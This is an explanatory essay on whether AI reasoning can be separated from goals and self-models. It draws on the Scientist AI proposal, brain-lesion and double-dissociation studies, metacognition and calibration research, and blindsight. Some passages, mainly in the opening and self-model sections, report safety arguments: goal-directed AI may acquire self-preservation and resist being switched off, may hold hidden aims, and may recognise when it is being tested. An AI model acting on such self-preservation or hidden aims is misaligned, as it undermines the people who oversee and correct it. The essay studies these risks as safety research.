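# Can capable reasoning be separated from agency and self-modeling?

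## What it would mean to reason without goals or a self-model

Non-agentic AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The proposal depends on a broader claim about minds, that reasoning can be separated from agency (the degree to which a system steers the world toward outcomes it prefers) and from self-modeling (holding and using information about oneself). Healthy adults have all three capacities, so ordinary experience is weak evidence about whether one requires the others. Better evidence comes from people who have lost one of them to brain damage and from artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their behavior from data. Researchers can remove parts of these networks and retrain them in ways no one could try on a person.

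The question matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because much of the worry about very capable systems concerns their goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues give the standard argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Whatever a system's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings. Self-preservation therefore serves almost any goal, and a system could acquire it without anyone having asked for it. But the argument applies only to a system that already has a goal. A system without one might be extremely capable and still have no reason to resist being switched off. Bengio and his colleagues propose such an alternative, the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system now under development at the nonprofit LawZero.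 It rests on a distinction that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that skews its predictions to bring about some outcome.

Prediction without preference is certainly possible. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point to the laws of physics, which give a system's future state from its present state without favoring any outcome. A computer simulation of the planets does the same. But the equations came from physicists, who had goals. It is still an open question whether broad, learned competence, the sort that lets a scientist judge an unfamiliar claim, is also possible without preferences.

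A system of this kind would need at least three abilities. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance should turn out true. It would have to combine facts learned separately into a conclusion that none of them contains alone. And it would have to plan, if only to predict what other agents will do and what would follow from a proposed action. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues defined reasoning as combining pieces of knowledge to make predictions or take actions, and planning as the special case of predicting which sequence of actions will succeed best. Planning in their sense can be explicit, as in a chess program that searches through lines of play, or implicit, as in a neural network that proposes a move immediately.

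The proposal is to remove persistent goals, which are preferences that a system carries from one task or moment to the next. Planning still needs a goal in some sense, but that goal can be temporary. A route-finding program, for example, takes its destination from the user and has none of its own once it has displayed the route. The proposal would also remove the persistent self-model, which is information about itself that a system keeps and continues to use.

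### The three pillars of agency

The Scientist AI papers break agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and the ability to draw inferences. Goal-directedness, the pillar that matters most here, means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.

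Under this definition, a chess engine is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to what the data show. If that training counts one category double, the classifier does have a preference. A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, is not goal-directed either, but post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant, typically makes it so. Fornasiere and colleagues add that even a base model often behaves like an agent when its prompt sets up a goal, because it is continuing the kind of text that agents write.

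According to the proposal, the dangers it describes require all three pillars. It is less settled, even among its proponents, how much safety comes from removing just one. The 2025 paper called this sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk, while the March 2026 restatement says only that the risks fall substantially. The design restricts two of the pillars, affordances and goal-directedness, and lets the third, intelligence, grow.

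Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that having a goal means having chosen what to value, and that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice and pursue it. This would imply that a system that starts afresh with every query has nowhere to keep a goal. But their claim is plausible only if "state" covers more than memory. The lopsided classifier in their example keeps no memory between inputs, yet it favors the same category every time because the preference is in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A chess engine whose memory is wiped after each game still plays to win the next one. A goal can also persist outside the model, because a scaffold (ordinary software that feeds a model its queries and acts on its outputs) can write the same goal into each query. Wiping the memory therefore removes only one place where a goal could persist, and most of the work has to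 be done in training, which must leave no preference in the model's weights.

Goal-directedness and self-modeling are both matters of degree, so the practical question is how far goal-directedness can fall before reasoning suffers. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, found no consensus on what an agent is, and note that some formal definitions include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They would reserve full agency for living organisms and say that AI "agents" give only the impression of it. They may be right philosophically, but a system that reliably steers events toward some outcome is a safety concern whether or not it has full agency. "Goal-directed" is best read here as describing the outcomes a system's outputs favor, without any claim about inner experience.

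### Four things called a self-model

"Self-model" is just as loose a term, and covers at least four things that need not stand or fall together.

A self-model can include several kinds of knowledge. One is memory of what happened to oneself and when. The nearest thing in an AI system is a stored log of earlier sessions. Another is knowledge of one's own traits. A person can know that they are stubborn or bad with names without recalling any episode that taught them this, and a language model may likewise hold facts about itself, such as its name and who built it. A third is a sense of one's present abilities, such as the feeling that an answer is within reach or that the one just given was a guess. The fourth is what AI researchers call situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, for example that someone is testing it.

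The Scientist AI papers exclude some kinds of self-information but not others. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues ruled out memory that lasts from one query to the next, and built-in situational awareness with it. They argued that an agent typically keeps a running record of its goals, attributes and place in the world, and that such a record could sustain a hidden aim. Yet in the same paper they proposed training the system to learn how much to trust its own outputs, which looks very much like a sense of present ability. According to the 2026 safety paper, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, should also be able to forecast the effects of its own answers once people receive them. That requires some representation of its situation, even if the query supplies it. The proposal therefore allows some self-information but excludes a persistent self-model that the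 system could use on its own behalf. Evidence that a system can reason without remembering its past would not show whether it can reason without a sense of its own uncertainty.

### What brain damage can show

Neuropsychologists study the mind partly through dissociations, cases in which injury removes one ability but spares another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes the classic example. After surgeons removed tissue from both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the theory of the day, which held that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, H.M. had lost only the second stage. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. The psychologist Tim Shallice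 recalled telling the colleague who reported the case that it was theoretically impossible.

H.M. and K.F. together form a double dissociation, in which each patient has kept the ability the other has lost. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who gave the idea its working definition in 1955, wanted the second case because the first may show only that one task is harder. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Both kinds of word rely on the same system rather than separate ones, but rare words require more of it, so a weakened system fails on them first.

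Even two opposite cases can mislead in this way. Suppose that tasks A and B draw on a single resource. As damage increases, performance on A falls steadily, while performance on B holds up well and then collapses. A mildly injured patient might score 70% on A and 95% on B, and a severely injured patient 40% on A and 20% on B. Each does better on a different task, though they differ only in how badly the same system is damaged. The severely injured patient's lower scores on both tasks hint at this. Shallice therefore compared the patients with each other, requiring the first to do better than the second on one task and worse on the other. Damage to a single resource can't produce that pattern, so long as losing more of the resource never improves performance.

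Some real pairs of patients pass the test. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites C.A.V., who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and P.W., who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. A computer model showed that such a pattern can arise without separate modules, or self-contained components, for the two kinds of word, contrary to the old inference about the brain. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, drew on a neural network that had learned to get from the spelling of 40 words to their meaning and then to their sound. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on a set of "clean-up" units that pull a rough meaning toward the exact one. Cutting connections to those units impaired the reading of concrete words most, while cutting connections between the letters and the next layer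 impaired abstract words most, even though both parts of the network served both kinds of word.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They argue that if enough copies of a network are damaged, a few in the tails of the bell curve will by chance lose much more of one skill than of the other. Bullinaria replies that many such results are artefacts of small networks, in which one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. These artefacts disappear in larger networks, but avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task requires. However, he also found that global damage to a large network without modules can still produce a strong double dissociation between common items that break a rule and rare items that follow it.

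The inference also fails in the other direction. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a study that systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and concludes that double dissociations typically will not reveal a system's real modules. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) shows that a single process could in principle account for any "pure" double dissociation between two brain regions in scans, though a more elaborate experimental design can help to rule that out. Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs judging on its merits. Davies thinks double dissociations were never proof, but shift the balance of support between theories, as evidence does in any science.

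These objections matter less for whether reasoning can be separated from agency, because they target the claim that the brain contains two separate mechanisms. Separability here requires only that one ability can continue without the other, and a single clean dissociation is enough to show that. If someone has entirely lost a faculty and still reasons at a normal level, then reasoning does not require that faculty at that moment, however the brain is wired.

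It is hard to show, however, that a patient has "entirely" lost a faculty or that their reasoning is "normal". A test of memory or initiative may be harder than the reasoning test it is compared with, so a patient could fail it and still have enough of the faculty left to support reasoning. A patient may also have found a workaround. That would show that the same result can be reached without the lost faculty, but not that healthy people reach it that way. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on how complete the loss was and how well the patient still reasons.

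### Using an ability and learning it

A more serious limit is that most patients in these studies fell ill or were injured as adults, after decades of learning to talk, argue, estimate and plan while they wanted things and knew who they were. Davies lists as one of neuropsychology's working assumptions that patients all had the same normal cognitive system before their injuries. A lesion can therefore show that someone can use an ability without some faculty, but not whether they could have learned it without that faculty.

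A system might need goals to learn to reason but not to keep reasoning afterward. Speech depends on hearing in a similar way. Adults who go deaf generally keep their speech, but a child born deaf will have great difficulty learning to speak without a hearing device or special teaching.

Bullinaria's networks suggest one way this could mislead. The items a network learns first and most thoroughly tend to be the last it loses under damage. So what survives an injury may be whatever the patient had practiced most, and a lifetime of practice might keep the patient reasoning long after the motives that drove the practice are gone.

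For AI, the question that matters is whether capable reasoning can develop without goals or a self-model. The long-term plan for the Scientist AI is to train a system from scratch so that it never develops preferences, rather than to build an agent and then remove its preferences. Lesion studies are more direct evidence about removal. Evidence about development has to come from people who lacked a faculty from early life and from networks trained only to predict accurately. Base models come closest, but they are an imperfect test because they learn from text written by people with goals and selves. Fornasiere and colleagues regard this as a problem for their own project, since a predictor trained on such text learns the patterns by which authors pursue their aims as well as facts about the world. A base model that reasons well shows that a learner need not have had goals of its own, but not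 that reasoning could have arisen with no goal-seekers anywhere in its history.

A brain and a network may also divide the same work differently, so a split in one doesn't guarantee a split in the other. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights of a model that names pictures and compared its mistakes with those of 88 people who had lost language abilities after a stroke. The model and the patients tended to produce six of the eight types of response on the same pictures, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. For the other two types, which are errors that depend on the sounds of words, the correlations were about 0.1 and not significant. The researchers had predicted this because the model produces fragments of text and has no stage for assembling sounds, which a stroke can damage in a patient.

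Similarities between language models and people also need careful interpretation. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that damaged language models' errors of meaning and errors of sound mapped onto different brain pathways, much as patients' errors do. But the researchers built their mapping from patients' data, and they acknowledge that the division may have come from that data.

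Failing to separate two functions in a network is also weak evidence that they are inseparable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 small cognitive tasks and tried to disable two unrelated tasks separately, scoring the result on an index of double dissociation. In one type of network, removing the units most involved in each task gave a score of 0.00, because the damage always spread to the other task. They then removed directions in the joint activity of many units, leaving the units themselves in place. The same type of network now scored 0.37, and 0.47 under a looser version of the method. If they had tested only single units, they would have judged the two tasks inseparable. An experiment in which a network's goals and reasoning fail together is similarly inconclusive until someone has tried other ways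 of separating them.

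## Calibration with and without self-monitoring

Calibrated confidence often doesn't require a self-model, though it seems the most likely to require one of all the abilities a non-agentic system would need. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer appears to be reporting on their own mind, but their confidence may just be the probability of an event in the world. For example, a forecaster can work out that there is a 70% chance of rain without considering their own abilities. If they then answer "yes, it will rain", the chance that this answer is right is also 70%.

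The two numbers differ when there is evidence about the person answering. A forecaster who has misjudged coastal storms all winter should be less sure of an answer than the weather data alone would suggest. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, give the example of a tennis player who is confident that a spot is out of the opponent's reach but doubts having hit the ball there. Only the second belief is about the player. The basic output of the Scientist AI's Predictor is a claim about the world. Whether the Predictor would also need to know something about itself depends on what makes confidence well calibrated.

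### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The second gives 90% to half the answers and 50% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a listener can use only the second forecaster's confidence to judge which answers to rely on. Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

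The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second scores 0.09 on the 90% answers and 0.25 on the 50% answers, for an average of 0.17. Neither forecaster has any calibration error, so the whole difference comes from sensitivity.

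Sensitivity can also exist without calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the confidence in the wrong ones is far too high. At 70% accuracy this person's Brier score would be about 0.29, worse than either forecaster's. Still, anyone who has seen the record can learn to read "99%" as "wrong". No such rule could help with the forecaster who always says 70%. An outsider can therefore correct poor calibration with a conversion table but cannot add sensitivity that way, because it has to come from the process that produced the answers.

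Sensitivity is awkward to measure because it tends to rise with skill at the task itself. Two people might be equally good at judging their own answers, but the one who sees the evidence more clearly will look better at it. Researchers deal with this by using signal detection theory, which treats each decision as an attempt to tell a signal from noise. Imagine someone judging whether faint patterns tilt left or right. Let H be the share of right-tilting patterns that they correctly call right-tilting, and F the share of left-tilting patterns that they wrongly call right-tilting. Their sensitivity on the task is

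d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of zero.

Meta-d′ puts confidence on the same scale as d′. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) defines it as the d′ that would have produced a person's confidence ratings if the person had used all the information behind their choices. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the available information, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. In one simulation with a d′ of 2, Fleming added random noise to the signal behind the confidence ratings but not to the signal behind the choices. The choices were as accurate as before, but the ratio fell to about 0.64. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if a person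 takes in more evidence after choosing.

### Confidence after brain damage

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) used this ratio to study seven patients who had lost tissue at the front of the brain in surgery for tumors or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients with temporal-lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In the perception task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and participants chose the one with more dots. In the memory task, they studied lists of 50 words and then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs. Participants did 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every choice.

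The perception task adjusted its difficulty to each person's performance, which kept all three groups at about 65% correct. Average confidence was also similar across the groups. But the prefrontal patients' efficiency ratio was only 0.46, compared with 0.84 for the temporal-lobe patients and 0.88 for the healthy participants. The prefrontal patients' confidence was a much poorer guide to which of their judgments about the dots were right, so they had become more like the forecaster who always says 70%. On the memory task, the same patients scored 1.04, close to the ideal and to the healthy group's 1.09.

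This result supports the conclusion that people can make a judgment normally while losing much of their ability to tell when it is right, so at least for perception, accurate confidence doesn't come automatically with accurate judgment. The result also fits better with several processes, each specific to one kind of judgment, than with a single self-monitor that produces confidence of every kind, because damage to a single monitor should have harmed confidence about memory too.

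Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a single dissociation, so judging one's perception may be more demanding than judging one's memory. They think this unlikely because the two tasks had the same format and the ratio allows for differences in performance. But the group was small, and some lesions extended beyond the region of interest. The contrast with the temporal-lobe patients was also borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another).

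Evidence from memory disorders also suggests a division between remembering and judging one's own memory. A person who can't recall an answer may still feel that they would recognize it, and researchers can check this feeling of knowing by offering a list of possible answers. Fleming and Dolan describe a study by Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows chronic alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. These patients' feelings of knowing were less accurate than those of other people with amnesia, but the two groups recognized answers equally well, so poor memory couldn't explain the difference. Later studies found inaccurate feelings of knowing in people with frontal-lobe damage who had no amnesia.

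Even within memory, predicting success and judging an answer already given seem to depend on partly different brain regions. In studies that Fleming and Dolan review, damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex made feelings of knowing less accurate but spared confidence in completed answers. Another study found the reverse, mainly after damage to the sides of the frontal lobes. This second finding fits poorly with the intact memory confidence of the seven patients in the 2014 study. Fleming and colleagues suggest that some older results may reflect the frontal lobes' role in memory itself, since not every study controlled for patients' memory performance.

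Other researchers have failed to find the basic effect. In *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*, Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about surgery on the same part of the brain. According to Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients*, they think many overlapping networks support such abilities, so the brain can keep them even after losing a lot of tissue. Brain stimulation results also conflict. Fleming and Dolan cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex lowered meta-d′ without affecting performance on a visual task, but Daniel Bor and colleagues found no such impairment when they repeated it in 2017.

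Animal experiments allow more precise lesions, but the groups are even smaller. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested three monkeys with damage to an upper part of the prefrontal cortex on their memory for positions on a screen. The monkeys could not rate their confidence, so the researchers counted fast responses as confident ones. The monkeys remembered the positions normally, but their confidence no longer tracked their accuracy when the choices were close together. The researchers also shuffled each monkey's data 1,000 times to see what scores chance would produce. One of the three monkeys with brain damage ranked higher against its shuffled scores than two of the six healthy monkeys did against theirs. The impairment was also in confidence about memory, the domain spared in the human patients.

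*Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task* gives somewhat better support for a split between perception and memory. It compared people on methadone treatment with controls, 47 participants in all. On a visual task, the methadone group had an efficiency ratio of 0.67, against 1.01 for the controls. On a memory task, the two groups' ratios were the same under one version of the measure (0.85) and close under another. Because drug dependence is not a focal lesion, this result is little evidence about which brain regions matter. Together, the studies make it likely that confidence can become a worse guide to accuracy while the underlying judgment stays intact. They are much weaker evidence about where in the brain this happens or how neatly it divides by type of task.

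### Blind insight

The opposite pattern would be someone who can't do the task but whose confidence still tracks their accuracy. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) looked for this pattern in eight experiments from one laboratory, with 450 students in total. The students memorized strings of letters and only afterward learned that the strings had followed a complex set of rules. They then judged whether new strings followed the same rules and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

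To find people who had learned nothing useful, the researchers selected those with a d′ of zero or below on the first three-quarters of the test. They analyzed only the last quarter, because reusing the trials on which they had selected people would have biased the result. The 33 people selected were still at chance in the last quarter, yet they were right 50% of the time when they had some confidence and only 42% of the time when they said they were guessing. Scott and colleagues named this blind insight because it reverses blindsight, in which patients respond accurately to things they deny seeing.

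The result is odd because people who could tell that their guesses were usually wrong could have switched those answers and been right 58% of the time. The information that lowered their confidence evidently did not influence their choice. Standard signal detection models can't produce this pattern, because in those models the same signal drives both the choice and the confidence rating. Scott and colleagues concluded that people must either draw on extra information when judging their confidence or use the same information differently.

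The finding is weaker than the sample of 450 suggests, because the effect rests on 33 people with about 15 trials each and has a p-value of 0.028. The researchers had first tried to select people on half of the trials, but that group went on to perform above chance and so couldn't be used for the test. The effect also comes from unusually bad guesses, since the confident answers were no better than chance. Scott and colleagues ruled out slips of the finger and ran simulations to check two other statistical explanations, so the result deserves to be taken seriously. But it is weak evidence for the second half of a double dissociation, especially when the evidence for the first half comes from surgical patients doing different tasks.

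### Why language models can be calibrated

None of these studies can show whether calibration could develop without goals. Tests of base models offer better evidence. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could give well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much weaker after post-training.

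The way base models learn explains much of this. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Suppose that across many passages a model gives 90% to a continuation that appears 70% of the time. Its average penalty, counting everything else as a single alternative, is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. Giving 70% instead would lower the penalty to about 0.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore tends to remove any mismatch between probability and frequency that the network can detect. The calculation involves texts and frequencies and doesn't include any description of the model itself.

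A model that is calibrated about the next piece of text may not be calibrated about meaning, because it can phrase one answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests whether models are calibrated about meaning. It samples many answers to each question from a model, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The tests covered four sets of questions and models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

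According to the researchers' theory, a model is calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts to write, how its own answers would be distributed. The theory implies that calibration should be fragile after post-training, which changes what the model is optimizing, and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The experiments confirmed both predictions. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they had to answer at once but systematically underconfident when they could reason first.

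A simple calculation shows how post-training could damage calibration. Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and those are the correct odds. If post-training gives one point for each right answer, a model that answers in proportion to its probabilities will average 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points, while one that always gives the likelier answer will average 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the network to put all its probability on an answer that is right 70% of the time. Real post-training uses more complicated rewards and doesn't always have this effect. Still, the training that makes models more goal-directed also tends to make their probabilities less accurate, so it is hard to argue that calibration depends on having goals.

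### How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones

Post-training does less obvious harm to sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, asked four small models 8,000 factual questions at each of seven randomness settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer, which the model already computes to write it. Two of the four models were the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, which makes them useful to compare.

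Meta-d′ requires a choice between two options, so Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right the confidence signal removes. On one set of questions, the signal removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base model and 26% for the post-trained one. On a second set, it removed 14.5% for the base model and 15.7% for the post-trained one. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers on the first set helped both models by a similar amount, raising accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base model and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the post-trained one. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training can distort what a confidence number means without destroying its information about whether an answer is right.

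Cacioli's paper also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That pattern came largely from the automatic scoring, which often marked long answers wrong even when they contained the right one. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, the relationship weakened on the first set of questions and disappeared on the second. Confidence was still least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. The models' self-knowledge, like the patients', varied from one subject to another.

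Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d′ itself in three larger models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 trials per task. Their efficiency ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, all below the ideal but well above zero. The healthy people judging dots had averaged 0.88, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

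Each trial in that experiment was a new conversation, so the models had no record of their earlier answers and couldn't learn during the experiment how reliable they were. Their confidence had to come from their training and the sentence they were given. This is fairly direct evidence that useful confidence doesn't need a running memory of oneself. It doesn't rule out a self-model stored in the weights. All three models had also been through post-training, so they are not examples of systems without preferences.

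A second experiment measured the models' caution separately from their ability to tell cases apart. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, the models usually became more reluctant to give it. GPT-5 shifted in the expected direction on every task. This is sensible behavior for a decision-maker, but a predictor's estimate should not change, because the consequences of an error have no bearing on whether a sentence is positive. In a non-agentic design, the probability would have to stay fixed while the person or program using it decided how much risk to accept.

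The same distinction applies to current figures on how often models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The lowest rate listed in the firm's *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the next lowest is 12%. The most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is far more capable and answers 67% of the questions correctly.

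A low rate doesn't show that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. A high rate might come from confidence that tracks accuracy poorly, or from training that rewards an attempt even when confidence is low. To distinguish these causes, a tester would have to compare confidence on right and wrong answers, as the meta-d′ studies do.

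### A self-model or a statistic

Showing that a system's confidence ratings are good does not settle whether it has to represent itself to produce them. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, point out that a confidence rating is about a person's decision but need not involve any representation of that decision. Someone comparing two circles of dots could base both the choice and the confidence on how different the circles looked. Their confidence would rise with the size of the difference, and the whole calculation would be about the dots.

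This account can't be complete for people. If one signal determined both choice and confidence, nothing could impair people's confidence judgments without also impairing their choices. The prefrontal patients in the 2014 study appear to be a counterexample, and Fleming and Dolan list others from drug studies and from differences between healthy people. Something separate must contribute to human confidence, but it might be modest. In Fleming's simulation, adding noise to the signal behind the ratings was enough to lower the ratio. Fleming, Dolan and Frith describe an artificial system in which a second network receives information about the first network's performance and learns to report how likely the first is to be right.

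That second network holds information about the system it belongs to, so it counts as a self-model under a broad definition. It corresponds to a sense of present ability, which the Scientist AI proposal allows. It needs no name, past or record of aims. Some evidence from patients suggests that people's confidence can also work separately from a fuller sense of self. In a study that Fleming, Dolan and Frith cite, people with schizophrenia had trouble judging how much control they had over events in a computer task, but they judged their own performance as accurately as other participants did.

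Monitoring can also work without informing a person's conscious view of themselves. Fleming and Dolan describe skilled typists who adjusted their typing slightly after real errors without being aware of them. They also accepted the blame for errors that the experimenters had secretly inserted on the screen. The process that regulated their typing evidently tracked errors more accurately than the process that produced their explanations, and did not depend on it.

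Language models seem to show a similar gap between internal signals and reports. Dai (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, found that when models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the ratings fell on three round numbers. The probabilities a model computes as it writes are far more finely graded. Cacioli describes those probabilities as a measure of fluency and does not take them as evidence that a model "knows that it knows". Servajean and Servajean are also noncommittal about whether the models in their experiments really monitor themselves. That question matters less for a non-agentic predictor than for a theory of mind, because a statistic that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones is useful whatever it represents. A system that outputs only a probability would also have no separate confidence report that could diverge from its judgment, as the patients' ratings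 did.

Calibration is harder when a model must reason at length. If the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* is right, a base model is calibrated when it can foresee its own answers. This foresight is a small piece of self-information that lasts only as long as the query, and the model loses it when the answer depends on pages of working it has yet to write. A predictor meant to judge scientific claims would often need such long reasoning, and the usual training on text would not make it calibrated in those cases. It would need training that scored its final probabilities against the truth. Developers can provide this feedback without giving the system a lasting record of itself.

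## Blindsight and the use of information a person denies having

Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area can correctly answer questions about things they say they can't see. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this condition blindsight. People with blindsight often deny having seen anything, so the gap between their performance and their awareness of it is wider than in the prefrontal patients described above. Those patients knew they had seen the dots and were only poor at telling which of their judgments were right.

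Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that most visual information passes through before it reaches other areas. Each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on the left leaves a person blind on the right. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes smaller pathways that bypass the damaged area. One runs through the superior colliculus, a structure that helps to direct the eyes. Another leads from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to an area that responds to motion. These pathways are the most likely source of the information that patients use.

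### Guesses that turn out to be right

Weiskrantz's first patient, D.B., reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the early experiments, in which researchers flashed a light on D.B.'s blind side and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he pointed with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance.

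These results are easy to overrate. The philosopher Ian Phillips notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that D.B. did no better than chance in later tests when the shapes were made of lines with matching orientations. D.B. couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. He probably distinguished X from O by the slant of the lines, without recognizing either shape. When two letters appeared together on his blind side, he couldn't tell whether they were the same.

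The most studied patient, G.Y., lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. As a boy he walked into lampposts on his right. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Kentridge and colleagues, a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals and G.Y. had to choose which. When he knew where the circle would appear, he was right 98% of the time at one position and 97% at another, but he reported awareness on only 65% and 62% of trials. Even if all his mistakes fell on trials where he reported no awareness, he was still right on more than 90% of those trials.

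A third patient, T.N., had lost vision on both sides but walked down a corridor unaided, steering around obstacles. *Unconscious knowledge* treats this as more impressive than guessing in a laboratory, because no one prompted each choice. Phillips notes that the case is controversial. It is also weak evidence of planning, since a person could get down a corridor by swerving away from the nearest obstacle, without planning a route.

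Researchers distinguish two types of blindsight. In type I, the person discriminates successfully but reports no awareness. In type II, they report some awareness, often a "feeling" that something happened, but deny that it is like seeing. The same person can show both types under different conditions. G.Y. compared his experience of moving objects to a black shadow moving on a black background.

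Derrien and colleagues add a third condition, blindsense, in which people can accurately report feeling that something has appeared but do no better than chance when they have to choose between alternatives. In one study, half the patients showed this pattern. Blindsense would complete a double dissociation between sensing a stimulus and discriminating it, but they acknowledge that the concept is still debated and needs further confirmation.

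### Betting on an answer

A patient who says "I saw nothing" may only mean that the experience was unlike ordinary sight. So in 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked G.Y. to bet on his answers. He was right 70% of the time about whether a stimulus had appeared on his blind side, but he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. This suggested that he didn't know when he was right.

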